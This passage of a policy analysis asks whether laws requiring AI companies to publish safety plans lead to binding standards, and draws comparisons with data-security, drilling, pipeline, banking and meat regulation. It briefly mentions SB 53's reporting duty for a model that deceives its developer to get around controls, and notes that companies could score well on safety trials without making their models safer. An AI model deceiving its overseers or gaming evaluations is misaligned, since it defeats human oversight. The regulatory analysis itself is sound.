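
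Krawiec's main historical case is about substitution. In the mid-1980s a whistleblower exposed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among American defence contractors. Fifty-five contractors agreed to write ethics codes, train their staff, set up hotlines and adopt procedures for reporting their own violations. Krawiec describes this as "a largely successful effort to fend off federal regulators".

The defence contractors' initiative then influenced federal law. Between 1987 and 1991, the US Sentencing Commission was writing rules for punishing companies convicted of crimes. Early drafts gave no credit for compliance programmes. The Commission considered basing fines on how blameworthy the company was, or on the harm it had caused and the chance of detection. Representatives of the initiative testified, and business groups lobbied. The final guidelines allowed fines to be cut by up to 60 percent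 for companies with compliance programmes.

That looks like substitution, but lobbying may not fully explain it. The Commission found both of its earlier ideas unworkable, especially the harm-based one, because nobody could reliably measure all the harm or the odds of detection. Difficulty in measuring harm also leads governments to choose plan rules. The defence code was voluntary, so it more closely resembles the plans AI companies wrote before any law required them than it does SB 53.

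The AI record so far gives the substitution claim mixed support. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year before signing SB 53, so SB 53 can't have displaced it. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, and eight Californian members of Congress asked for a veto. The members complained in their letter that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and neglected present harms such as misinformation and discrimination. In the passage The New Republic quotes, they don't argue that the companies' voluntary plans made the bill unnecessary. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that resembled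 existing industry practice became law. So if California hadn't passed a plan law in 2025, it probably wouldn't have passed any AI safety law.

New York is a better case for the critics. Its legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, with a reasonableness test, when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The governor signed the act that December, and an amendment in March 2026 brought its text close to California's. SB 53 gave a ready model to anyone who wanted a lighter law. It is less clear whether SB 53 changed the outcome, because CSIS reports fierce opposition to the RAISE Act's original requirement for outside evaluation, and similar opposition had helped defeat SB 1047 when no state had a plan law.

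Critics have firmer evidence that SB 53 leaves officials without the means to go further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what legislators had given up to satisfy opponents.

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Version the legislature passed |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| The Attorney General could change by regulation which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology recommends such changes to the legislature each year |
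| Penalties up to $10 million | Penalties up to $1 million |
| Some incidents reportable before anyone suffered harm | Those incidents reportable only if harm resulted |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |

The change to incident reporting most weakens the hope that regulators will learn enough to write binding rules. Norway's regulator learned from near-misses, but under SB 53 a developer doesn't have to report the theft of its model weights as a critical incident unless the theft leads to death or injury. The main exception to this harm requirement is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

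The power that the Attorney General lost concerned only which developers the law covers. Neither the earlier text nor the final one let the Attorney General set a safety limit. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations likewise cover only how the law defines the models and developers it covers. No official has to tell the legislature whether the limits in companies' plans are good enough.

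The critics' claim that officials stop wanting to go further is the weakest of the four. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who worked on SB 53, told The New Republic that some companies hope to embed themselves so quickly that they can prevent meaningful oversight by the time the public demands change. But companies could do that without a plan law, and Calvin supports SB 53. California's government has since proposed baseline standards set by the state. In June 2026 the federal government, which generally opposes state regulation of AI, was alarmed enough to use export controls, a blunt tool, to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

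The substitution argument is strongest for a federal plan law. ARI points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 fairly easily, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree it needs updating. If Congress copied SB 53 and also barred states from going further, a weak first version could last a long time. ARI proposes giving a federal agency authority to change which developers and incidents the law covers and to set standards, drawn partly from the best of the companies' own commitments. On that last point, ARI agrees with people who expect plans to lead to binding rules, provided that the law gives someone the power to write them.

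## The view that plans should remain the main form of AI regulation

Some scholars want plans to stay at the centre of AI regulation, because they think AI varies too much and changes too quickly for fixed rules to protect the public well. They reject the assumption that plan laws ought to end in binding standards, which the optimists and the critics share even though they disagree about whether it will happen.

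Cary Coglianese, the law professor who co-wrote *Management-Based Regulation*, has developed this view with the computer scientist Colton Crum. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they object to the popular idea that AI needs guardrails. A guardrail works because engineers know where the road runs, and nobody has to attend to it once it is up. A leash lets a dog explore, but it protects passers-by only while someone holds it. They want the law to require the same continuing attention from companies, which would have to look for risks, write procedures to control them, check the results and correct mistakes for as long as the product is in use.

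### Why fixed rules might fail

If a regulator tries to prevent discrimination by banning developers from using race as a variable, a model can still discriminate through zip codes, which often correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum add that such a ban could backfire if it stops developers from finding and correcting the bias.

In a companion paper, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) also doubt that any regulator could specify in advance how to build a model safely. They point out that small changes in training data or hardware can alter a model's behaviour, and that developers often can't reproduce the same model twice.

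Setting an outcome and leaving the method to the company avoids that problem, but a general-purpose model can be put to uses that the regulator's test doesn't cover. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses such a model to take orders. A regulator could test whether it takes them correctly, but that test would not cover the model's answers if the restaurant also let it handle questions about allergens, where a mistake could kill someone. Outcomes such as safety are also hard to define. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese asks "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" and argues that outcome rules can't work until regulators can answer in terms they can measure.

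The best argument for plans is that they can cover hazards nobody has identified yet. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, and the human safety driver was distracted. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculative, and a rule requiring night tests could have worked just as well. But a regulator would have had to think of that rule before the crash, whereas a good plan law requires the company to keep looking for hazards it has missed.

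Coglianese and Crum also cite studies finding that planning laws reduced toxic pollution and food poisoning. Researchers could detect those effects because governments already collect data on pollution and illness. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a plan prevented, so a failing AI planning law could look successful for years.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier AI only partly meets Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for planning rules, that outcomes are hard to measure and that firms differ from one another.

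The small number of AI companies fits poorly with the case for plans. Coglianese and Lazer treat a large number of regulated firms as a sign of variety. One chemical-safety rule they studied covers more than 25,000 facilities, and American food regulators found that no two juice processors worked in the same way, even when they made comparable products. By contrast, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under SB 53's main duties at about five to eight, few enough that a regulator could get to know each one well.

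The variety that Coglianese and Crum emphasise is mostly in how people use AI, such as for driving, cancer screening, hiring and conversation. Frontier safety laws cover only a short list of catastrophic risks from a few very general models. These models have many uses, and some routes to catastrophe may be unknown, but the laws' narrow scope still removes much of the variety that makes a single rule look unworkable.

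The speed at which AI companies change their methods is a much better argument for plans. Five companies that all build large language models may use similar methods, but they change those methods so quickly that a rule requiring a particular safeguard could be out of date before it takes effect.

The difficulty of measuring risk also favours plans, though less than it might seem. Coglianese and Lazer note that government often has no good measure of accident risk other than the disaster itself. However, a close proxy is enough. For example, regulators can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it uses, without detectors. A trial of how much a model helps novices plan laboratory work is also an indirect measure, but nobody knows how its scores relate to deaths from biological weapons, whereas chemistry fixes the relation between fuel and carbon dioxide. Companies might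 also learn to score well on the trial without making their models safer.

Coglianese and Lazer say that regulators can apply the theory's conditions to each part of a problem separately, which seems like the right approach for frontier AI. It may be easier to inspect how a company protects its model weights than to assess the chance that a model deceives its developer, so a fixed rule could suit weight security and a plan could suit deception. A legislator who accepts the whole theory could therefore still want binding standards for some hazards now.

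Meeting the two conditions isn't enough to make a plan law work. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the regulator can't judge how well a company has planned, the company will probably write the plan that costs it least. They suggest involving the regulator early where it is unclear what makes a plan acceptable. The regulator could approve plans before companies use them, but this becomes too expensive when there are many sites. When they wrote, Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, but the United States, whose food regulator had fewer resources, didn't. With five to eight companies, reading the plans would be cheap, but hiring people who can judge them would not be. The theory behind plan laws therefore supports a stronger law than California's, under which no official approves the plan.

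### Supporting plans and opposing limits

Some people prefer plans to fixed limits because they want less regulation of AI. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, from the free-market think tank R Street, contrasts "permissionless innovation" with precautionary rules, which it likens to treating new algorithms as guilty until proven innocent. R Street later criticised California's vetoed SB 1047 as "maximalist". It also objected that an executive order Governor Newsom signed about 18 months after the veto imposed stringent standards without a sound analytical basis.

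Coglianese and Crum also worry that rigid rules would deprive society of useful innovations, but they want much more oversight than that worry implies. They call for audits by regulators or outside firms and suggest that regulators could demand access to companies' documents and training data. They would consider requiring companies to get their plans approved for kinds of models that have already caused trouble. They expect that without continuing oversight, companies will start to produce plans "in the most pro forma manner". Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that the evidence that planning rules work in the long term is less clear and that companies' diligence may fade.

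Someone who opposes binding limits may be content with a plan law that nobody enforces, but under Coglianese and Crum's argument that law has failed, because nobody oversees the companies. A company that wants light regulation can quote their case against fixed rules and leave out their case for oversight, so it is worth asking anyone who defends plans whether they also support audits and a well-staffed regulator. Illinois's audits come closer to what Coglianese and Crum describe than anything in SB 53.

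They also accept some fixed rules. If a user asks a chatbot how to commit self-harm, they say, the law might require the chatbot to give information about a crisis hotline. The hazard is specific and the right response is fairly clear. They would keep the plan requirement alongside such rules to catch everything else, and they reject the idea that fixed rules could take over as the main form of regulation.

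### China's numerical rules

Coglianese and Crum suspect that outcome standards are infeasible in many cases, if not most, but they do not claim that nobody can write a fixed numerical rule for general-purpose AI. China is a useful test of that stronger claim, because its government has written such rules.

The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public and lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, defamation and intellectual property infringement. The table gives its main pass marks.

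| What the tester measures | Pass mark | Status in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in each source of training data, before and after collection | No more than 5% | Main text |
| Model outputs that contain none of the 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Training data that passes after filtering | At least 96% in manual checks, 98% in automated checks | Reference appendix |
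| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Reference appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | No more than 5% | Reference appendix |

The standard covers the variety of uses by sampling them. Its appendix describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, from which testers draw at least 1,000. To keep up with change, testers update the questions at least once a month and a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords at least once a week, while the pass marks stay fixed. The government made up for its lack of inside knowledge by including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted the text. That gave regulated companies a chance to ask for pass marks they could easily meet.

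A commercial catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes the standard as "recommended", so it is less binding than the numbers suggest. It may still have practical force because, according to its text, it supports the official filing and registration of AI services. Under the earlier technical document, which appears in ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers were to submit a safety assessment when they filed. But CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

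The 90 percent figure also depends on the questions. The standard sets the size and coverage of the question bank but doesn't supply the questions, so a provider that writes its own could make them easy. Two services that both score 92 percent may respond very differently to a determined user. Still, the standard is good evidence that variety and speed don't prevent a government from setting numerical limits for general-purpose AI. It is much weaker evidence that such limits make AI services safer, because a written pass mark doesn't show how the services behave.

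### Why content is easier to measure than catastrophe

A reviewer can usually tell by reading an answer whether it contains a slur or a defamatory claim. But whether an answer brings someone closer to a biological weapon depends on what that person already knows, what materials they have and which later steps would stop them. Measuring that properly takes a trial with human participants, which is slower and more expensive than reading 1,000 answers.

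The government also decides what counts as forbidden content, so it can set a pass mark without estimating how much harm each bad answer does. It would have to estimate harm to set a limit on catastrophic risk.

Average failure rates are also a better test for content than for catastrophic misuse. A service can meet China's output standard with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable if each bad answer does little harm, but not if the answers are working instructions for making a pathogen. Requiring a perfect score wouldn't fully solve the problem. If a model gives no bad answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.3 percent. At a rate of 0.3 percent, attackers who made 100,000 attempts could still get about 300 harmful answers. The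 number could be higher, because attackers look for wording that works instead of asking typical questions.

China's documents are consistent with this explanation. The 31 risks in the national standard do not explicitly include biological weapons or loss of control of a model. The earlier technical document told providers to "pay close attention" to long-term risks, which is closer to a planning duty than to a limit.

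Regulators could still set numerical requirements for particular safeguards against catastrophe. China's refusal tests are a helpful model because they check whether a model refuses too little and whether it refuses too much. A regulator could require every model to refuse at least 99 percent of a secret set of questions about growing dangerous pathogens, and no more than 5 percent of ordinary biology questions. Without the second requirement, a company could pass by refusing to discuss biology. Such a rule would set a common minimum but would not measure the remaining risk, since attackers could still rephrase their questions or get help elsewhere. It is similar to the crisis-hotline rule that Coglianese and Crum accept, so it is compatible with their argument wherever a hazard is specific enough to write good test questions about.

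## Industries where binding rules followed mandated plans

American data-security regulators arrived at roughly the compromise that Coglianese and Crum would accept, a few fixed rules inside a broader duty to plan. Offshore drilling, gas pipelines and banking also ended up with binding requirements after a period in which companies made many of the decisions themselves. Because all of these industries got binding rules, they can't show how often mandated plans lead to them, and other industries went the opposite way. These cases are more useful for finding out why the rules came and whether the plans contributed.

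### Data security

In 1999 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies to set standards for protecting financial customers' information. The FTC's Safeguards Rule took effect in May 2003 and applied to businesses such as mortgage brokers, finance companies and tax preparers. Each had to write a security programme, identify foreseeable risks, and design, test and adjust safeguards against them. Bamberger used the rule as an example of delegation with a test of quality. When the FTC proposed amending the rule in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2019), it explained that it had originally left out the details so that companies could adapt their programmes to their own business and to new threats.

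The FTC learned little from the rule about what worked. Companies had to write programmes but didn't have to file them, so the Commission had no collection of plans to compare. The change began in 2016, when the Commission asked in a periodic review of its rules whether to add more specific requirements. Several trade groups opposed this, arguing that detailed rules would slow companies' response to new threats, hold back innovation and encourage a checklist mentality. Among those asking for stricter rules was The Clearing House, a payments company owned by the largest commercial banks, which wanted large financial technology companies to face rules closer to those that banks already followed. Banks had a reason to want this, since it would put their competitors under similar rules.

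The Commission based its 2019 proposal mainly on a regulation New York had adopted in 2017 and a model law written by state insurance commissioners. It then held a workshop with about 20 security experts and published the final rule in December 2021.

That rule, the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), requires companies to encrypt customer information in storage and when they send it over outside networks. Anyone using a company's information systems must log in with multi-factor authentication, which requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical token. Companies must also either monitor their systems continuously or both run a simulated attack every year and check for vulnerabilities every six months. Most of the other requirements still name a subject, such as access controls, and let the company choose the method. The FTC described encryption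 and multi-factor authentication as the two more prescriptive elements, and a company can replace either with another control if the person responsible for its security programme approves.

The Commission gave three main reasons for fixing these safeguards:

- The technology had settled. Security experts almost universally recommended encryption, and it had become cheap. By contrast, the Commission declined to require encryption of data while a computer is using it, because too few companies had adopted the technology.
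- The FTC couldn't visit every company. Bank regulators can leave more to a bank's judgment because their examiners regularly check its security. A rule that companies must follow without ever meeting an official has to say more.
- Companies already had security programmes. The Commission pointed out that they could compare an existing programme with the new rule and fill the gaps without starting from scratch.

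The companies' existing programmes are the best evidence that the plan duty helped, because they made the binding rule cheaper to meet and gave the FTC an answer to complaints about cost. But the other two reasons for the change had nothing to do with the plans. Encryption became cheaper because the technology improved, and the FTC's workshop would have been just as useful if no company had written a programme. So the evidence shows that plans made the change easier, but not that they caused it or brought it forward.

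The change took about eighteen and a half years. Shortly before parts of the rule were due to apply in December 2022, the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2022) postponed them to June 2023.

#### New York's financial regulator

New York's Department of Financial Services moved much faster, and its history is especially relevant because it also houses the state's new AI office. Its cybersecurity regulation took effect in March 2017. The regulation required banks, insurers and other licensed companies to assess their own risks, build a security programme based on that assessment, certify compliance every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

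The 2017 regulation left many decisions to companies but required a few specific technical controls from the start. Companies had to use multi-factor login for anyone connecting to their internal networks from outside. For other access, a company's risk assessment determined which controls it needed, which could include multi-factor login.

Incident reports showed the New York Department of Financial Services that weak multi-factor login was the security gap attackers exploited most often at financial companies, according to Faegre Drinker's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues New Guidance on Multi-Factor Authentication* (December 2021). Usually a company lacked multi-factor login, had only partly installed it or had set it up wrongly. Between January 2020 and July 2021, reported incidents linked to such failures affected more than 18.3 million consumers. The department had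 brought its first case under the regulation in July 2020, over a breach at a title insurer (Insurance Journal, 2022).

No single disaster triggered the November 2023 amendment. On its *Cybersecurity Resource Center* page, the department says that attacks had become easier and more common, that better controls were available at reasonable cost, and that investigating hundreds of incidents had taught it how much companies could do to protect themselves. Since 1 November 2025, companies have had to require multi-factor login for anyone using any of their systems, from any location, unless their chief information security officer approves an equivalent control in writing. Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) describes the department as resolute in setting standards for larger companies instead of deferring to their own decisions about risk.

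The rule took less than seven years to arrive, and New York's Department of Financial Services has since become more specific. Ropes & Gray's *NYDFS Regulated Entities Face Stronger Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) reports that the department followed the rule's last phase with "highly prescriptive" answers to questions about multi-factor login. While developing the rule, the department made some concessions to industry, including exempting more small companies from many of the requirements.

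New York is good evidence that a plan law can lead to a binding standard. Officials used incident reports required by the regulation to identify a specific weakness, then wrote a rule to fix it. But they seem to have learned mostly from reports and investigations of failures, and little in the department's account suggests that they learned from comparing companies' written programmes.

The department could also act without the legislature. NYDFS issued the *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) under its general powers in the state's banking, insurance and financial services laws. The AI office will also receive incident reports, but it has no express power to set thresholds, so it may need the legislature's help to fix a common weakness found in those reports.

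#### Health data

The federal Security Rule for health data dates from 2003, and the government has not yet adopted a binding replacement. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must assess their risks and protect patients' records, but many of the listed controls, such as encryption, are "addressable". An organisation can decide that one of these isn't reasonable in its circumstances, write down why, and use a suitable alternative. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove most of that choice and require encryption and multi-factor login, with limited exceptions.

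The proposal's trigger resembled New York's. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) reports that the proposal responded to a large rise between 2018 and 2023 in reported breaches affecting at least 500 people each. However, a separate 2009 law created the duty to report those breaches, so this evidence did not come from the planning rule.

The department published the proposal two weeks before a new administration took office, and Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that it drew nearly 5,000 comments. The government's regulatory agenda had listed May 2026 for the final rule, but the 2026 edition moved it to the "long-term" list with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Even if the department meets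 that date, the change will have taken 24 years. The federal department had breach data and the legal power to write rules, as New York's did, but these don't seem to be enough without officials who want to finish the rule.

### Offshore drilling

American offshore regulators promoted safety management systems for almost two decades before requiring them. From 1991 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, encouraged companies to control hazards through a written management system. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, then published a recommended practice for doing so, RP 75. Companies could choose how much of it to follow, if any. Separate technical rules for drilling equipment already existed, so companies had this choice only over how they organised their safety work.

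MMS moved slowly towards a mandate. In 2006 it asked for views on options ranging from voluntary to mandatory and from partial to comprehensive, according to its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas*. It received eight comments. In 2009 it proposed to require four elements of a management system. It was still working on the final rule in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill.

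Six months later the agency's successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE, 2010), made all of RP 75 mandatory. The agency's *SEMS Fact Sheet* correctly notes that it had proposed the rule before the explosion. But that proposal was narrower and in its fourth year of discussion, so the disaster probably broadened the final rule and sped it up.

The 2010 rule turned the offshore drilling industry's voluntary practice into a legal duty, roughly as SB 53 did for AI, but it was still a rule requiring plans. According to Offshore's *API, BSEE release new standards, rules*, the regulator later strengthened it by requiring audits from accredited outside firms. Illinois has done much the same for AI companies.

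The binding standards came separately. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore safety in 2011, says in its final drilling-safety rule (BSEE, 2012) that an interim version appeared on 14 October 2010, the day before the Federal Register published the mandatory plan rule. Oil & Gas Journal's *BSEE issues final offshore drilling safety regulations* says the final version strengthened requirements for safety equipment, well control and preventing blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well. In April 2016, BSEE issued a more detailed rule on blowout preventers, the large valve assemblies that seal a well in an emergency, in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016).

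In offshore drilling, the plan mandate can't have led to the first binding rule, because the same blowout prompted both within a day of each other. The mandate might have influenced the 2016 rule, but that rule also drew heavily on investigations of the blowout. This history therefore shows that an accident can lead to binding rules, but it gives almost no evidence that the plans helped.

The regulator also loosened some of the binding requirements. In 2019 it revised the well-control rule so that companies no longer had to use verification firms approved by the agency, although the firms still had to be independent. In 2023, under another administration, it tightened parts of the rule again. A separate rule on oil and gas production equipment, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018), also removed provisions the agency considered unnecessary burdens.

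### Gas pipelines

Federal pipeline rules left operators with more technical decisions. They required "integrity management" programmes for oil pipelines from about 2000 and for large long-distance natural gas pipelines from late 2003. An operator had to identify the stretches where a rupture would do the most harm, work out what threatened each one, choose a way to inspect for those threats, and repair what it found. An inspection method that finds corrosion may miss a bad weld, so an operator that misjudged the threat could choose an inspection that failed to detect the real defect.

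Many older gas pipelines were also exempt from strength testing. An operator could set a line's maximum pressure at the highest pressure it had run at during a five-year period before the federal rules began, according to Babst Calland's *Pipeline Safety Alert*.

In September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. The records of the operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, described the failed section as seamless pipe, but it had defective welded seams. According to *PHMSA Issues Three New Rules to Promote Pipeline Safety* (Weiler, 2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't write safety rules, found that the operator's integrity programme was inadequate and had failed to detect the defective section.

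San Bruno shows a danger in relying on a company's own analysis. The operator had a programme, as the law required, but built it partly on false information about its own pipe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by underestimating what its model can do and then carefully following the safeguards for a less capable model.

In 2011 Congress told the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), to make operators confirm the safe pressure of certain higher-risk gas lines. PHMSA issued the binding rule in October 2019, about 16 years after the gas planning rule and nine years after the explosion. PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2019) cites Congress's instructions and the accident board's recommendations as grounds for the rule. Operators have until 2035 to confirm the maximum pressure of the lines it covers by an approved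 method, such as a pressure test or replacing the pipe. They must also verify what their pipes are made of and inspect some sections outside the high-consequence areas, according to The PIOGA Press, a Pennsylvania oil and gas trade magazine.

The mandated plans deserve some credit for the pipeline rule, because the regulator thought periodic inspections were useful enough to extend to more pipelines. But the binding pressure requirement came from an accident that a company's plan had failed to prevent. For that part of the rule, the evidence shows only that it came after the plans.

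PHMSA relaxed the rule slightly within a year. Four industry associations had asked it to reconsider, and in July 2020 it changed the record-keeping requirements (PHMSA, 2020).

### Bank capital

Banking regulators set the minimum amount of capital themselves, but let some banks estimate how risky their own loans were. Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. The main international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose members are expected to put its agreements into national law.

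Under the original 1988 agreement, known as Basel I, a bank needed capital worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Each type of loan had a fixed weight, and most loans to companies counted in full, however safe the borrower was. Basel II, agreed in June 2004, allowed banks, if their supervisors approved, to use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default and, under the more advanced option, how much the bank would lose. A formula turned these estimates into a weight. Lower estimates reduced the capital a bank needed, so its shareholders stood to gain from optimistic models.

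The 2008 financial crisis discredited many banks' estimates of risk and started a long revision of the rules, although models for ordinary loans weren't solely to blame. The largest American commercial banks, for example, were still using the older capital rules for their loans when the crisis began. The Basel Committee first raised capital requirements for banks' trading activities, in 2009. Its wider 2010 reform, Basel III, raised the quantity and quality of capital that banks needed. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which compares capital with a bank's total exposures without using risk weights, so a bad risk model can't reduce the capital this ratio requires.

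Supervisors later learned more about the models by comparing them. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same set of real borrowers, including governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank at either extreme, those differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent up or down by about two percentage points. Like the common trial in the invented example of five AI developers, the exercise showed supervisors which banks had unusually generous models, which they couldn't easily see from a bank's own documents.

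In December 2017 the Committee limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Its "output floor" requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what they would be under the Committee's standardised method, which uses fixed weights.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standardised method, while its own models put the figure at $50 billion. The floor is $72.5 billion, which is higher than the models' figure, so the bank has to use it. At 8 percent, the results are:

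- own models, no floor: 8% × $50 billion = $4 billion of capital
- with the floor: 8% × $72.5 billion = $5.8 billion
- standardised method alone: 8% × $100 billion = $8 billion

The floor raises this bank's capital requirement by $1.8 billion, but the requirement is still $2.2 billion lower than under the standardised method. If the bank's models had produced $80 billion of risk-weighted assets, the floor would not have changed the requirement. The floor therefore lets banks keep using their models but limits how far the most optimistic ones can reduce required capital.

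The Basel Committee had evidence that banks' risk models varied too much, but that evidence did not show where to set the floor. In 2016 it was considering floors from 60 to 90 percent, and it settled on 72.5 percent only after a long dispute in which some European countries wanted a softer rule. Regulators comparing AI companies' limits on biological assistance would face the same problem, and they would also lack the standardised method that bank supervisors had used, in some form, since 1988.

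Banking is moderately good evidence that allowing companies discretion for a period helped regulators write a better limit. Comparing banks' models gave supervisors a reason, beyond the crisis itself, to limit the use of those models. But the crisis created the political will to act, and the standardised method that made a floor possible was older than the models.

The floor came 13 and a half years after Basel II. During the pandemic the Committee postponed its start by a year, so that the full 72.5 percent would apply from 2028, and the European Union has set a later timetable. The floor matters less in the United States, because a 2010 law already makes the largest banks meet capital requirements under both their own models and an American standardised method. The bank in the example would need $8 billion if the American method gave the same $100 billion figure. In July 2023 American regulators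 proposed rules that included the 72.5 percent floor and would have stopped banks from using their own models for credit risk. Banks campaigned hard against the proposal. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to rewrite it, and the agencies never adopted the 2023 version.

### Intervals and triggers

The table measures how long binding rules took to arrive, from two starting points. The first is when a rule required companies to plan or, for banks, allowed them to use their own models. The second is the event or evidence that prompted the change. Counting from the second is more useful for predicting what would happen with AI after a serious incident, but it depends on a judgment about what the trigger was, which is easy to make for an explosion and harder for a gradual rise in data breaches.

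| Regime | Companies' discretion began | Binding rule | Years between | Trigger | Years from trigger to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | May 2003 | December 2021 | 18½ | Periodic review, 2016 | 5 |
| New York financial cybersecurity | March 2017 | November 2023 | 6½ | Incident reports, summarised in December 2021 | 2 |
| Health-data Security Rule | 2003 | None yet; proposed January 2025, projected for July 2027 | At least 24 | Rise in large breaches, 2018 to 2023 | At least 4 after the end of that period |
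| Offshore drilling | Voluntary from 1991; mandatory plans October 2010 | Interim drilling rule, October 2010; well-control rule, April 2016 | 0 and 5½ after mandatory plans | Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | ½ and 6 |
| Gas pipelines | Late 2003 | October 2019 | 16 | San Bruno explosion, September 2010 | 9 |
| Bank capital | June 2004 | December 2017 | 13½ | Financial crisis, 2008 | 9 |

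## Industries where mandated plans stayed flexible or binding rules were undone

In July 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), ordered every meat and poultry plant to write a plan for controlling its own hazards, and in the same rule limited how often Salmonella bacteria could turn up in a plant's raw products. Pipeline and banking regulators took more than a decade to introduce both plans and binding limits. The meat and poultry plans are still mandatory, but in 2001 a court took away the department's power to enforce the Salmonella limits. Chemical security, chemical accident prevention and pipeline cybersecurity have similar histories, in which binding rules never arrived, didn't last or gave way to plans.

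### Meat and poultry

The 1996 rule followed a 1993 outbreak caused by another bacterium, the dangerous E. coli strain O157:H7. Undercooked hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children and made 732 other people ill, according to the National Law Review's *FSIS Reflects on 25 Years of HACCP*.

Under hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a plant identifies where contamination could enter its process, chooses the points where it can prevent or remove it, and monitors those points. *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), presents this as a move away from detailed rules. Until then, the agency had set exact cooking times and temperatures for many products and had approved plants' blueprints and equipment. FSIS argued that such uniform rules kept plants from adopting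 new technology.

The Salmonella limits were supposed to show whether the plans worked. A plant that failed three rounds of tests in a row would lose its federal inspectors, and it couldn't legally sell meat without them. FSIS based each limit on how common Salmonella already was in that product nationwide, so for ground beef no more than 7.5 percent of samples could test positive. This method spared FSIS from deciding how much Salmonella was tolerable. It resembles taking the middle figure from five AI companies' plans.

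Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef-grinding company, started its HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS found Salmonella in 47 percent of its samples in the first round of tests and 20.8 percent in the second. When the company was about to fail the third round, FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme Beef sued on the day they were due to leave.

Federal law required the Department of Agriculture to keep "adulterated" meat off the market, including meat that a plant had held in insanitary conditions that might have "rendered" it injurious to health. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), Judge Patrick Higginbotham reasoned for a unanimous appeals court that "rendered" means something must change for the worse inside the plant. Supreme Beef said its Salmonella had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and the department didn't dispute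 this.

The department's best argument was that a plant with a lot of Salmonella probably had poor controls against other bacteria too. Higginbotham replied that FSIS tested only the finished meat, so its results couldn't show whether the plant or its supplier was dirty. Also testing the meat on arrival wouldn't have made the limit lawful. The court also held that Salmonella alone didn't legally make raw meat injurious to health, because normal cooking kills it.

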